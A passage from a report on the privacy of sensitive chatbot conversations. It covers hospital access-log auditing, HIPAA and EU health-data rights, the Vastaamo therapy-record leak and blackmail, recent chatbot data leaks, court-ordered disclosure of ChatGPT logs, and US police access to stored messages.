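Haga explained that the work was slow because someone had to go through the log line by line and decide whether each person belonged to the treatment team. The first three of five steps took about eight hours, which the hospital estimated was a third to a half of the whole job. A full check would therefore take 16 to 24 hours, and an employee who did nothing else for 1,600 hours a year would check 67 to 100 records.

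The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens decided that random samples and complaints were not enough and that a hospital must check systematically for signs of misuse. It accepted Haga's plan to review every break-glass access, in which an employee overrides the normal permissions, each week. But that review misses employees who snoop within their normal permissions, and a sample of six records a year gave the hospital little chance of catching them. Computable reported Haga's reply that the law doesn't specify how many checks a hospital must make. The Dutch security standard says only that hospitals should review their logs regularly.

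The fine was 460,000 euros. According to Enforcement Tracker, it fell to 350,000 after a court ruling in 2021. The fine was also for a second fault, since staff could log in with only a username and password. This makes the log less reliable too, because an employee who borrows a colleague's password is recorded under the colleague's name.

In 2021 the regulator that fined Haga also fined the Amsterdam hospital OLVG 440,000 euros, partly for poor checks on who opened records, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021). Privacy Matters' *The Netherlands* reports that OLVG had made two random and eight incidental checks in fifteen and a half months.

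Haga found its snoopers because nearly two hundred people had opened one famous patient's file. If a neighbour of Marta's worked there and opened her file once, that would add one line to the log, and a check of six records a year would almost certainly miss it.

### The American rules

HIPAA rarely covers consumer chatbots, but under 45 CFR 164.312(b) the organisations it does cover must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system containing electronic health information. The same section, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires a unique name or number for each user and a procedure for accessing records in an emergency. Another provision, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), requires these organisations to review audit logs and access reports regularly and to sanction staff who break the security policies.

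HIPAA's security rules don't specify which events a hospital must log or how long it must keep the entries, as d3rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* points out.

HIPAA's six-year retention period covers documentation, though it is easy to misread as a rule about logs. eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003) applies it to a hospital's written security policies and to the record of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the security rules require it to document. A hospital must therefore keep its policy on who may open psychiatric records until six years after it last used that policy. The provision doesn't mention the raw log, which has a line for every opened file. A cautious hospital might still keep that log for six years, for instance to prove that it carried out its reviews. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* quotes a parallel six-year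 period in HIPAA's privacy rules, which also concerns documentation.

HIPAA gives American patients no general right to see the log. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures to outsiders, but the list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the hospital's own operations, and it doesn't show which employees looked at the file. An American nurse in the position of the applicant in *I v. Finland* could complain to the hospital or the government, but could not use this rule to find out which colleagues had opened her file.

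HIPAA has separate rules for psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on the content of counselling conversations, kept apart from the rest of the medical record. Session times, prescriptions, test results and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms and progress don't count, and doctors treating the patient can normally read them without asking her. Anyone who wants the notes themselves generally needs her written authorisation. The exceptions include the therapist's own use of them in treatment, supervised training within the organisation, the organisation's defence if the patient sues, and a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety. HIPAA doesn't give the patient a right to read the notes.

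This arrangement works because most colleagues need only the conclusions from a conversation. A ward nurse should know that a patient is at risk of suicide and which drugs she takes, but rarely needs to know what the patient told her therapist about God. A chatbot provider could divide Marta's log similarly, so that many employees could see the model version and that a helpline appeared, but very few could read what she wrote. HIPAA would not require this even if it applied to the provider, because no mental health professional wrote the log.

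### The European right to see who looked

Article 9 of the European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing medical records across the member states, lets patients find out about any access to their electronic health data by health professionals through the system, including by automatic notification. The information is free, must arrive without delay, and must stay available for at least three years after each access. It covers who opened the data, when, and which data they opened, but not why.

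Member states may restrict this right in exceptional circumstances, if there are factual indications that telling the patient would endanger a health professional's vital interests or rights, or the patient's own care. The wording on identity is also loose enough that a hospital might give only its own name, because it requires information on "the healthcare provider or other individuals" who had access. The applicant in *I v. Finland* already knew which hospital it was. Three years would also have been too short for her, unless she had checked the list earlier than she complained.

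Article 8 lets patients block health professionals from all or part of their records, and those professionals must not be able to see that a block exists. The secrecy makes sense because a visible block on a psychiatric file would reveal much of what the patient wanted to hide. Article 11 allows staff to override the block if a patient's life is at stake, but the system must log the override in a form the patient can easily find and understand.

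The regulation entered into force in March 2025 and, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), applies in stages from March 2027. Patients get these rights in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for test results, images and discharge reports. Under the regulation, general-purpose software is not a health record system even when a hospital uses it, so chatbot logs are not covered.

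Marta does have a weaker right under the GDPR. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a customer and employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account data. The Court of Justice held that people may learn when staff consulted their data and for what purpose. They may learn the employees' names only if they need them to exercise their rights effectively, and the employees' own rights must be taken into account. Marta could therefore ask a chatbot provider whether anyone had opened her conversation, when and why. A full answer would give her the reason, which Article 9 of the health regulation leaves out, but probably no name.

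### Whether auditing works

The best evidence comes from a trial at a large American academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system had caught opening records without authority between January and July 2018. Of these, 219 were chosen at random to receive an email the same night, saying that the system had identified an access with no known work-related purpose and that such access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email, and the centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

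| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

That is a large difference for one email. It probably worked because employees who received it learned that someone had noticed, while unwarned employees had no way of knowing this. In 313 of the 326 repeat violations by unwarned staff, the employee went back to the same patient's record. So these employees mostly had a particular person in mind, perhaps a relative, a colleague or a former partner, rather than browsing at random.

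Jiang and colleagues' trial covered one centre for seven months. It measured only repeat offences, so it doesn't show that monitoring prevents first offences. The system that triggered the warning emails also counted later violations, and it might have missed warned employees who switched to a colleague's login. Culbertson works for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The paper is also careless in places. Its title calls the trial "nonrandomized" although its methods section describes random selection, and the statistical paragraph refers to an unrelated comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs. These problems don't plausibly explain a gap between 2% and 40%, but another hospital should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figure.

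A survey of 303 employees at a large medical centre in Taiwan, reported in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, fits the same explanation. Employees who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they would follow the privacy rules. But stated intentions are much weaker evidence than what people do when they can easily open a neighbour's record.

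Haga's figure of 16 to 24 hours per record explains the interest in automated checks. Simple software applies fixed rules, such as an alert when someone opens records at night or opens far more than usual. Newer systems learn what normal work looks like and flag departures. Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, trained a neural network to compress and then reconstruct ordinary access patterns. If the network reconstructs a new pattern badly, the pattern is unusual and someone should look at it. The model reached an F1 score of 0.93 and raised fewer false alarms than two older methods.

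However, the researchers tested it on an artificial log they had generated, because hospitals rarely share real ones. They designed both the normal and the suspicious behaviour, which makes the task easier than finding one nurse who opens records out of curiosity among thousands who open them for work. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real audit logs are rare. Until more hospitals allow such tests, the score is a good enough reason to try the system, but it doesn't show that the system would have caught the staff at Haga.

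The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* warns that audit logs can be inaccurate, that vendors differ in what they record and in how much detail, and that an entry may contain too little information to explain what someone was doing. An access log also does little against an outsider who copies an entire database, as a hacker did at the Finnish therapy company Vastaamo.

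### Where chatbot providers differ from hospitals

Most hospital checks depend on whether the employee who opened a record was treating the patient. A chatbot provider has no treatment team to compare its log with, so it would have to record a reason each time a reviewer opened a conversation. For instance, it could assign each conversation to a named reviewer for a stated purpose. Conversations opened without an assignment would then be easy to spot.

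The Finnish government told the European Court that a hospital can't verify every request for a record in advance, because doctors often need one at once. An AI provider's job is easier in this respect, because grading a chatbot's reply can wait until the next day. The provider could therefore keep a conversation closed until a second person approves the request, and allow emergency access without that approval only when someone may be about to die.

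Misuse of permitted access is harder to detect at a provider than in a hospital. Suppose the provider assigns Marta's conversation to a reviewer from her town. He grades the reply, recognises the treasurer and tells his sister. He had permission and a work reason to open the conversation, so the log contains one ordinary entry. The provider can reduce this risk only before he opens it, by removing identifying details or assigning the work to someone far away.

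Nearly all the repeat offenders in the trial went back to the same patient, which suggests a more specific danger, that staff will seek out a particular person. Oversight of users requires some employees to be able to search for an account by name or email address. An investigator with that access could look up his former wife, which a reviewer who receives random conversations without names can't do. Investigators' searches should be checked most closely, even though they may be a small share of all the times staff open a conversation.

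OpenAI and Google both let contractors read some conversations, and sanctions may deter these readers less than they deter hospital staff. A nurse who snoops can lose her job and her licence, but a contractor's employee has no licence to lose and may work for a foreign firm that the provider can punish only by ending a contract. If the provider logs only the firm's name, it repeats the mistake of the Finnish hospital, which recorded the department but not the person. In health care, HIPAA deals with this by applying its audit rules directly to companies that handle records for hospitals.

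Providers also can't expect many complaints. The Finnish nurse became suspicious because she worked with the people who seemed to know her secret, and patients and employees prompted six of Haga's seven checks in 2018. Marta will never meet her reviewer or hear him mention what he read, so she has no reason to ask for a check unless the provider tells her that someone opened the conversation.

But telling her is also risky, because an access log can reveal that someone sought help. An entry showing that a suicide-response team opened Marta's conversation at 2:31 a.m. reveals the most sensitive fact about that night, even though it quotes nothing she wrote. Under the broad European interpretation of health data, the entry itself very probably qualifies. If the provider kept it for three years, as the new European rules require for medical records, it would outlast the conversation, which she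 deleted on the eleventh day. An automatic notification could also appear on a tablet she shares with her family.

Haga's policy had a similar problem. It called for a fuller check of the log whenever the selected file involved psychiatry, psychology or sexually transmitted disease, so whoever does these checks learns which patients belong in those groups. A chatbot provider could log a neutral code instead of the team's name, so that an employee glancing at the log would learn less about Marta. But Marta would then need a private way to find out what the code meant. Otherwise she would know that a stranger had read her confession, but not why.

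## What leaks of therapy notes and chatbot conversations have done

Private disclosures can also reach people outside the company, when a stranger copies a whole database or a share button makes a private chat public on the web. The best-documented leak is from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company whose patients received blackmail demands by email in 2020.

### How the Vastaamo records got out

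The Finnish district court judgment *Tuomio R23 3965* (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus, 2024) describes the records held by Vastaamo, a therapy company that opened in 2008 and saw nearly 50,000 clients, including children, over about 600,000 visits. Some had trouble coping with work or a relationship, and the most seriously ill had thoughts of suicide. Some of the therapists' entries recorded only that a patient had come, while others described the patient's condition and private life in detail.

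The company kept these notes in a database it had built itself, together with patients' names and contact details. The leaked data also included social security numbers, according to *Vastaamo Data Breach*, a page on Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether their email address has leaked. Therapists needed to access the database over the internet, but from November 2017 to March 2019 anyone could access it without a password. The company had neither encrypted the records nor replaced the names with codes, and its firewall was deficient, according to the lawyer Hård af Segerstad (2026) in *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence*.

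On the evening of 25 November 2018, an outsider scanning the internet for badly protected servers found Vastaamo's. Early the next morning, someone connected to the database for just under four minutes, long enough to copy the records of about 33,000 patients.

In March 2019 an attacker deleted Vastaamo's database and left a ransom message. Finland's data protection regulator later concluded that the company must have realised that month that an outsider might have the records, according to the EDPB's *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022). Vastaamo told neither the regulator nor its patients.

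### The blackmail

On 28 September 2020, 22 months after Vastaamo's database was copied, someone emailed the company's chief executive and two of its engineers to say he had it. He soon demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth about 366,000 euros. The company refused and went to the police.

On 21 October the blackmailer, who called himself ransom_man, published 100 patients' records on Tor, a network that hides where a website is located. He promised 100 more each day until Vastaamo paid, and released the second batch the next day. He also posted the chief executive's home address and the email addresses of police officers he had found among the patients. On 23 October he mistakenly uploaded the entire home folder of the server he was using. The police downloaded it before the site disappeared, and their technical investigation started with it.

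The next day he emailed nearly 28,000 patients, threatening to publish their notes unless they paid 200 euros in bitcoin within 24 hours or 500 euros within three days. Twenty people paid, but FBC News reports that the mistaken upload had already exposed the whole database and that the records are still on the darknet.

### The harm to patients

More than 24,000 people reported receiving a demand, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Many victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. The appeal court found that the crimes had caused exceptional harm to especially vulnerable people.

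Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for some of the victims, told the district court that her firm had heard from people whose relatives had killed themselves after the Vastaamo records appeared online (Dissent (2024), *Vastaamo victims' lawyer*, relaying a Finnish news report). Raiskio represented one side, and some of the patients were already suicidal. Her statement therefore doesn't establish how many deaths the leak caused, but it would also be wrong to assume that it caused none.

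Leaked therapy notes can also hurt people who never saw a therapist. The article *Cybersecurity* cites abusers whom a patient names in a session and relatives listed as emergency contacts. It also warns that a cyberattack can bring on or worsen anxiety, insomnia and suicidal behaviour, which are among the problems people take to therapy.

Victims of the Vastaamo leak can receive 1,000 to 2,000 euros for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their notes were, according to recent decisions of Finland's Insurance Court (Piiroinen, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*, 2026). The court had just raised the awards of 11 victims (Kaleva, *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia*, 2026). Somebody therefore has to read the notes again, or at least classify them, to decide each award.

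### The fine and the criminal cases

The regulator fined Vastaamo 608,000 euros in December 2021. It considered the negligence extremely serious and the failure to report the breach intentional. The law firm Roschier (2022) calculates that the fine was 4.16% of the company's 2020 turnover. That is about 18 euros per patient. Vastaamo had gone bankrupt that February. A bankrupt company's estate pays fines only after all other claims, so the fine did not reduce the money available to victims and may have cost the company very little.

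In February 2023, French police arrested Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finnish hacker, near Paris, where he was living under a false identity, according to Journal-News. Prosecutors linked him to the blackmailer's server through a login key and the internet address of a London flat where he had lived. They also said that the 0.1 bitcoin police had sent the blackmailer as bait had ended up in Kivimäki's bank account. He denied everything and said that other people had used the same servers and keys.

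In April 2024 the district court convicted him of offences including aggravated data breach, nearly 21,000 attempts at aggravated blackmail and more than 9,200 counts of spreading private information. It sentenced him to six years and three months, when the maximum was seven years, according to MTV Uutiset. During the appeal, prosecutors also charged a man living in Estonia with aiding the attempt to blackmail Vastaamo.

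The appeal court released Kivimäki in September 2025 because he had already spent so long in custody. In February 2026 it raised his sentence to six years and 11 months, one month short of the maximum because he had agreed on compensation with some victims. On 13 July the Supreme Court refused to hear his case, making the conviction final. Police issued a wanted notice so that he would serve the rest of his sentence, and his lawyer thought he was abroad, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026).

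In a separate trial, a district court convicted the company's former chief executive for failing to encrypt the records or replace names with codes, but the Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted him in December 2025. The GDPR mentions both measures only as examples of suitable security, and Finnish health law at the time required neither, so he had not broken a clearly defined duty. Prosecutors had until 16 February 2026 to seek leave to appeal. Hård af Segerstad wonders when a manager could ever be criminally liable for poor security if these failures were not enough. The same reasoning would probably protect the head of a chatbot company, since no law specifies exactly how a general chatbot provider must encrypt users' conversations.

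### What would have limited the damage

A password and a working firewall might have stopped the copying. A chatbot provider can learn more from asking what would have helped after an intruder got in.

Encrypting each note with a key held on another machine would have prevented the intruder from reading or publishing what patients had told their therapists. He would still have copied a list of patients, which is harmful in itself. Encrypting the server's disk would not have helped, because a running database decrypts its contents for anyone with access.

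Storing the notes separately from patients' names would have made the blackmail harder. Investigators found that the blackmailer had turned the database into one text file per patient, and he needed an email address for each. If the notes had carried only codes, and the names and addresses had been on a separately protected server, he could still have published the notes but could not have written to 28,000 people. Some patients would have been recognisable from the notes themselves, as Marta would be from the parish accounts. Separation would also not have helped if both servers had been accessible without a password.

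Shorter retention would have protected former patients but not those in treatment in November 2018. Vastaamo could not have shortened it much, because Finnish rules require clinics to keep patient records for decades. A chatbot provider has no such duty and can delete far more.

Vastaamo's database log and its hosting company's traffic records later allowed investigators to time the intrusion to the second, but nobody acted on them for 22 months, which was too late to protect anyone. An automatic alert about an outsider's connection might have led Vastaamo to secure the database before the attack in March 2019. The alert would not have brought the records back, but patients could have had almost two years' warning instead of learning of the theft from the newspapers or the blackmailer.

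The best protections for Marta's conversation, then, are separate keys for the text and separate storage for the account details, both of which must be in place before an intruder breaks in.

### Chatbot conversations

Vastaamo's records leaked because the company left a system open by mistake and somebody deliberately took the data. Chatbot conversations have also leaked because confusing design led users to publish them without realising it. Christakis also lists trackers and stolen passwords as causes, and expects the danger to grow as chatbots gain access to people's email and files.

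The table covers six incidents from January 2025 to early 2026. The counts come from the security companies Wiz and Cybernews, the news outlets Fast Company, Forbes and 404 Media, and, for OmniGPT, the hacker.

| Reported | Service | Amount | Cause | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Over 1 million log lines | Misconfiguration | Chat histories, secret keys, technical data |
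| February 2025 | OmniGPT | 34 million lines of messages, about 30,000 users | Intrusion, by the hacker's account | Chats, email addresses, phone numbers |
| July–August 2025 | ChatGPT, shared chats | About 4,500, later nearly 100,000 | Confusing design | Mental health, relationships, work |
| August 2025 | Grok, shared chats | Over 370,000 | Confusing design | Medical and psychological questions, a password |
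| October 2025 | Chattee and GiMe (companion apps) | 43 million messages, over 400,000 users | Misconfiguration | Intimate chats, photos and videos |
| January–February 2026 | Chat & Ask AI | About 300 million messages, over 25 million users | Misconfiguration | Chat histories, including questions about suicide |

DeepSeek had left a database without a password, open to anyone who found its address, much as Vastaamo had. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz could not know whether someone with bad intentions had found it first, and the same uncertainty applies to the other open databases.

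The two sharing cases differ in how much choice users had. On ChatGPT, users who created a link to a chat could also tick a box to make it "discoverable", and smaller text explained that the chat might then appear in web searches. Many people evidently ticked the box without understanding this. OpenAI withdrew the option and asked search engines to remove the pages, but by then a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of them. Grok's share button created a public web page without warning users that search engines could list it. If Marta had used it to send her conversation to one trusted friend, a stranger searching for her parish might have found it. Encryption would not have helped her, because the button was designed to publish the conversation.

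Chat & Ask AI sends its users' questions to other companies' models. Someone who has read OpenAI's or Anthropic's privacy terms may therefore still be confiding in another company that stores the text much less securely. Cybernews found no names in the companion apps' data, but it found IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with data from other leaks.

None of these six incidents is known to have led to blackmail on Vastaamo's scale. One reason may be that the Vastaamo blackmailer had a full set of names, email addresses and notes, whereas most of the exposed chats didn't include an easy way to contact the person. OmniGPT's data is the exception, if the hacker described it truthfully. Another reason may be that researchers found most of the open databases and reported them instead of using them.

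Browser extensions can also leak conversations. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy and related extensions, with about eight million users in total, were copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and passing them to a data broker. The extensions' privacy terms mentioned the collection, but the store page advertised protection. No chatbot provider had suffered a breach, and deleting a chat at OpenAI would not have removed the broker's copy.

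### Exposures of religious life

The best-known exposures of people's religious lives also came from data that companies traded openly. Muslim Pro, an app that shows prayer times and the direction of Mecca, had about 98 million downloads in 2020. That November, the news site Motherboard reported that the app was sending users' locations to X-Mode, a data broker whose customers included U.S. military contractors. Muslim Pro denied selling data to the military and cut ties with X-Mode.

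The report did not show that anyone had used the data against a particular worshipper. But location data from such an app reveals the user's probable religion even if the user never goes near a mosque. Norway's regulator similarly found that using Grindr reveals something about a person's sexual orientation. In 2024 the FTC banned X-Mode and its successor from selling data about visits to sensitive places, including places of worship.

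In July 2021 Jeffrey Burrill, a Catholic priest, resigned as general secretary of the American bishops' conference. The Catholic news site The Pillar had obtained commercial app data that identified devices by number instead of listing users' names. Someone had repeatedly used Grindr on one device. That device had also been at the conference's offices, at a residence for its staff, at meetings Burrill attended and at addresses connected with his family, so The Pillar concluded that it was his. The Washington Post later reported that a group of Catholics in Colorado had spent at least four million dollars on similar data to identify priests who used gay dating apps, and had passed its findings to bishops.

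Burrill returned to parish work the next year and sued Grindr in 2024. His case suggests that some people would go to as much trouble as the identification experiments described earlier required, even to identify a private person. Burrill held a prominent office, but the Colorado group was looking for priests in general. It acted from conviction and didn't want a ransom, so the risk of arrest for blackmail would not have deterred it. Someone in Marta's parish might have similar motives, though less money.

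Data that a company sells can also leak from the buyer. In January 2025 a hacker broke into Gravy Analytics, another location broker. 404 Media reported that the stolen files listed Muslim prayer apps and Christian Bible apps, among others.

There is no well-known leak of conversations from a chatbot built for religious advice. The nearest case is Pray.com, a Christian app that is not a chatbot. In 2020, researchers at vpnMentor, a website about privacy software, found that the app had left files open to the public, including church membership lists, donation records and contacts from users' phones.

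People also discuss faith with general chatbots, so larger leaks may well have exposed private messages about religion without attracting notice. In Zaman and Garimella's audit of ChatGPT messages, roughly 1% touched on religion, though that figure is probably too high. If the share were a tenth of that in the 300 million messages exposed from Chat & Ask AI, about 300,000 of them would still touch on religion.

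### How often confidences escape

Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these cases because we don't know how many services store such conversations or how many of them have leaked. The amounts in the table also measure different things, since a log line may be a fragment of one message, while a shared chat may contain dozens of messages.

The known leaks are also unrepresentative. Researchers find many open databases by scanning the internet, and they publish what they find. A competent intruder who wants to sell conversations or use them secretly has good reason to stay silent. Vastaamo's patients learned of the theft only because the thief demanded money. If he had kept the copy to himself, the breach might never have become public, since the company had already concealed the attack of March 2019. The large share of misconfigurations in the table may therefore reflect who looks for leaks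 as much as how leaks happen.

The table contains no case in which an intruder took stored conversations in bulk from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. This is mild evidence that the largest providers protect their databases better than small app developers do, but not that they are safe, because a single breach at one of them could expose more people than every incident in the table combined.

Regulators are in the best position to count breaches among chatbot providers. The GDPR obliges companies to keep an internal record of every personal data breach and to report most of them, so a regulator could publish a total without naming anyone. The total would still miss companies that hide a breach, as Vastaamo did. The European Commission has proposed requiring reports only when a high risk is likely, which would make the total less complete because regulators would no longer hear about many of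 the smaller incidents. Christakis points out that reporting rules also don't address how much sensitive text a provider holds, or in what form, when a breach happens.

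## How courts and police obtain stored conversations

Courts and police can lawfully demand stored conversations, and a provider's promise to use its logs only for safety doesn't bind them. If the text exists and a judge considers it relevant to a lawsuit or a crime, the provider will usually have to produce it. The largest test of this so far came from a dispute about newspaper articles.

### The order to keep deleted chats

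In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. Other newspapers and many authors brought similar suits, and Judge Sidney Stein is now hearing 16 of these cases together in federal court in Manhattan. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most disputes about evidence.

The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's past replies because these might show it reproducing their articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the replies. Wang at first refused to make the company keep everything, and asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, but did not say whether it would do either without an order. On 13 May 2025, in *Order* (Wang, 2025), she directed it to preserve and segregate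 all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

A legal hold normally covers records connected with the people or events in a case, but this one covered almost anyone who deleted a chat. Suarez and Mieczkowski note in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that it reached even sessions users had marked as temporary. Under the order's wording, if Marta had written in June 2025 and deleted the chat on the eleventh day, it would have disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate store.

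OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The parties could still use what OpenAI had already preserved.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted, temporary and enterprise chats. The sample therefore doesn't include the deleted chats that OpenAI had to preserve in 2025.

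The two sides then disagreed about what their agreement required. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' work, while the newspapers wanted the whole sample. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it in de-identified form, and on 3 December she refused to reconsider.

In its objection to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited the newspapers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had a specific connection to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. Practically all the others came from people with no part in the case and no chance to object. OpenAI added that its de-identification process was not designed to remove medical or financial details that don't identify anyone. It proposed matching strings of words to find the relevant chats and using classifiers to count what people did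 in the rest. It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had let the Times withhold its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which the newspaper wanted to protect as journalistic material.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. Because he was reviewing another judge's decision, he considered only whether she had made a clear error or misapplied the law, and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had done neither. He accepted that unrelated chats were relevant to OpenAI's main defence, fair use. This exception in American copyright law depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers replace the original articles, and evidence of what people ordinarily ask helps to show whether they do.

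He relied on three privacy safeguards. The sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company was removing identifiers, and a protective order limited who could see the evidence and what they could do with it. He also found no legal authority requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations involving hundreds of innocent people. Stein answered that investigators had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications" (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).

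His reasoning on relevance is convincing, since OpenAI can hardly base a defence on how people use ChatGPT and then withhold the evidence. The argument about voluntariness is weaker. Someone like Marta submits her words to get a reply, and having a newspaper's expert read them is no less painful for her because OpenAI obtained them lawfully.

### Protective orders and strangers to the case

The harm the order does depends on who reads the chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts may see the chats, and that they may not pass them on or use them commercially. Ryan Kriger, a former FTC privacy lawyer, told the outlet that he couldn't imagine the lawyers trying to identify anyone. Matthew Sag, who teaches AI law at Emory University, warned against overdramatising a transfer of data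 for analysis. They are probably right that the risk of identification is low. Removing names protects people poorly against a neighbour or a determined searcher, but an analyst counting questions about the news has little reason to identify anyone.

Still, a protective order governs only what happens after the first disclosure. The appeals court made the same point about the wiretaps in *Rajaratnam*, holding that such an order was not enough to protect the callers' privacy. Users also depend on the provider to argue for them, and providers differ. In a separate suit by music publishers, Anthropic offered to produce a sample of five million conversations, and Wang cited that case against OpenAI.

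Kriger criticized OpenAI more bluntly: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." The newspapers could ask for old chats only because OpenAI still had them.

### From 20 million to 108 million

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected texts. They are therefore more likely than later logs to contain copied articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes the logs as "recently discovered" and reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards for them in a confidential settlement conference.

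Accounts of the case often cite 108 million conversations, which is the total of 20 million and 88 million. Christakis writes of "a further 108 million de-identified conversations in all", which readers could easily take to mean 108 million on top of the 20 million, or 128 million.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company has complied with the order for the first 20 million, and that access controls are designed to prevent the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. The page covers events up to the end of October 2026 but doesn't mention the 88 million. In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and for concealing tools that could search ChatGPT's outputs for the newspapers' content, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. At the start of November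 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main claims without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Users and data protection regulators want a company to delete old chats promptly, but the request for sanctions shows that the company's opponents may call this destruction of evidence if it could already foresee a lawsuit. A short retention period is much easier to defend if the company adopted it before anyone threatened to sue.

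### What American police need

Apart from the referrals that providers make on their own initiative, police in the United States mostly obtain stored data under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The more a demand reveals, the more the police must show:

| Demand | Who approves it | What police must show | What it could obtain about Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Nobody outside the police | Nothing | No disclosure, but the provider must keep a copy for 90 days, and police can renew this once |
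| Subpoena | A prosecutor or grand jury, in most cases | Possible relevance to an investigation | Her name, contact and payment details, and the times she logged in |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to the investigation | Other records about her account, but not what she wrote |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The full text of her messages and the replies |

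Christakis points out that a preservation request keeps stored conversations available to the police even if the user later deletes them. If the police had sent one on the tenth day, Marta's deletion on the eleventh would have made no difference to them, and she would not have known.

Congress wrote the Act decades before chatbots existed, so lawyers have to fit prompts into categories meant for email and remote data processing. The surveillance experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue that the Act protects prompts sent to an AI service, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026). The Act allows police to get some older messages without a warrant, but a federal appeals court held this unconstitutional for emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and the large email companies have insisted on warrants since. EFF notes that OpenAI explicitly accepts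 the warrant requirement for chatbots, while Anthropic could be more precise.

It is less clear how the law classifies safety scores. A score showing that a classifier flagged Marta's conversation for suicide contains none of her words, so police might argue that it is only a record about her account, a kind of record they can get with a court order. They would then get her most sensitive disclosure under a lower legal standard than the one for the text. ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks such orders may no longer be enough for some equally sensitive data after the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, discussed below.

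The need for a warrant makes stored conversations harder to obtain, but judges issue warrants regularly. In June 2026 a Manhattan judge refused to cancel one for the ChatGPT records of Kim, a defendant accused of securities fraud. Kim said the records would expose his defence strategy. The judge postponed that question and allowed him to claim privilege over particular items.

According to its transparency report, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and gave authorities information from 132 accounts. These numbers have very likely grown since. They are also tiny beside the 20 million conversations covered by one civil order, which a report limited to government requests would not count. EFF asks companies to report bulk demands separately because a single one can affect more people than hundreds of ordinary warrants.

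### Reverse-prompt warrants

Police use an ordinary warrant to obtain the chats of a named suspect or account, and a reverse-prompt warrant to have the provider identify who typed a given text. The reverse-prompt warrant follows two older types of reverse warrant. Police use geofence warrants to identify every phone near a place at a certain time, and keyword warrants to identify everyone who searched for a certain term.

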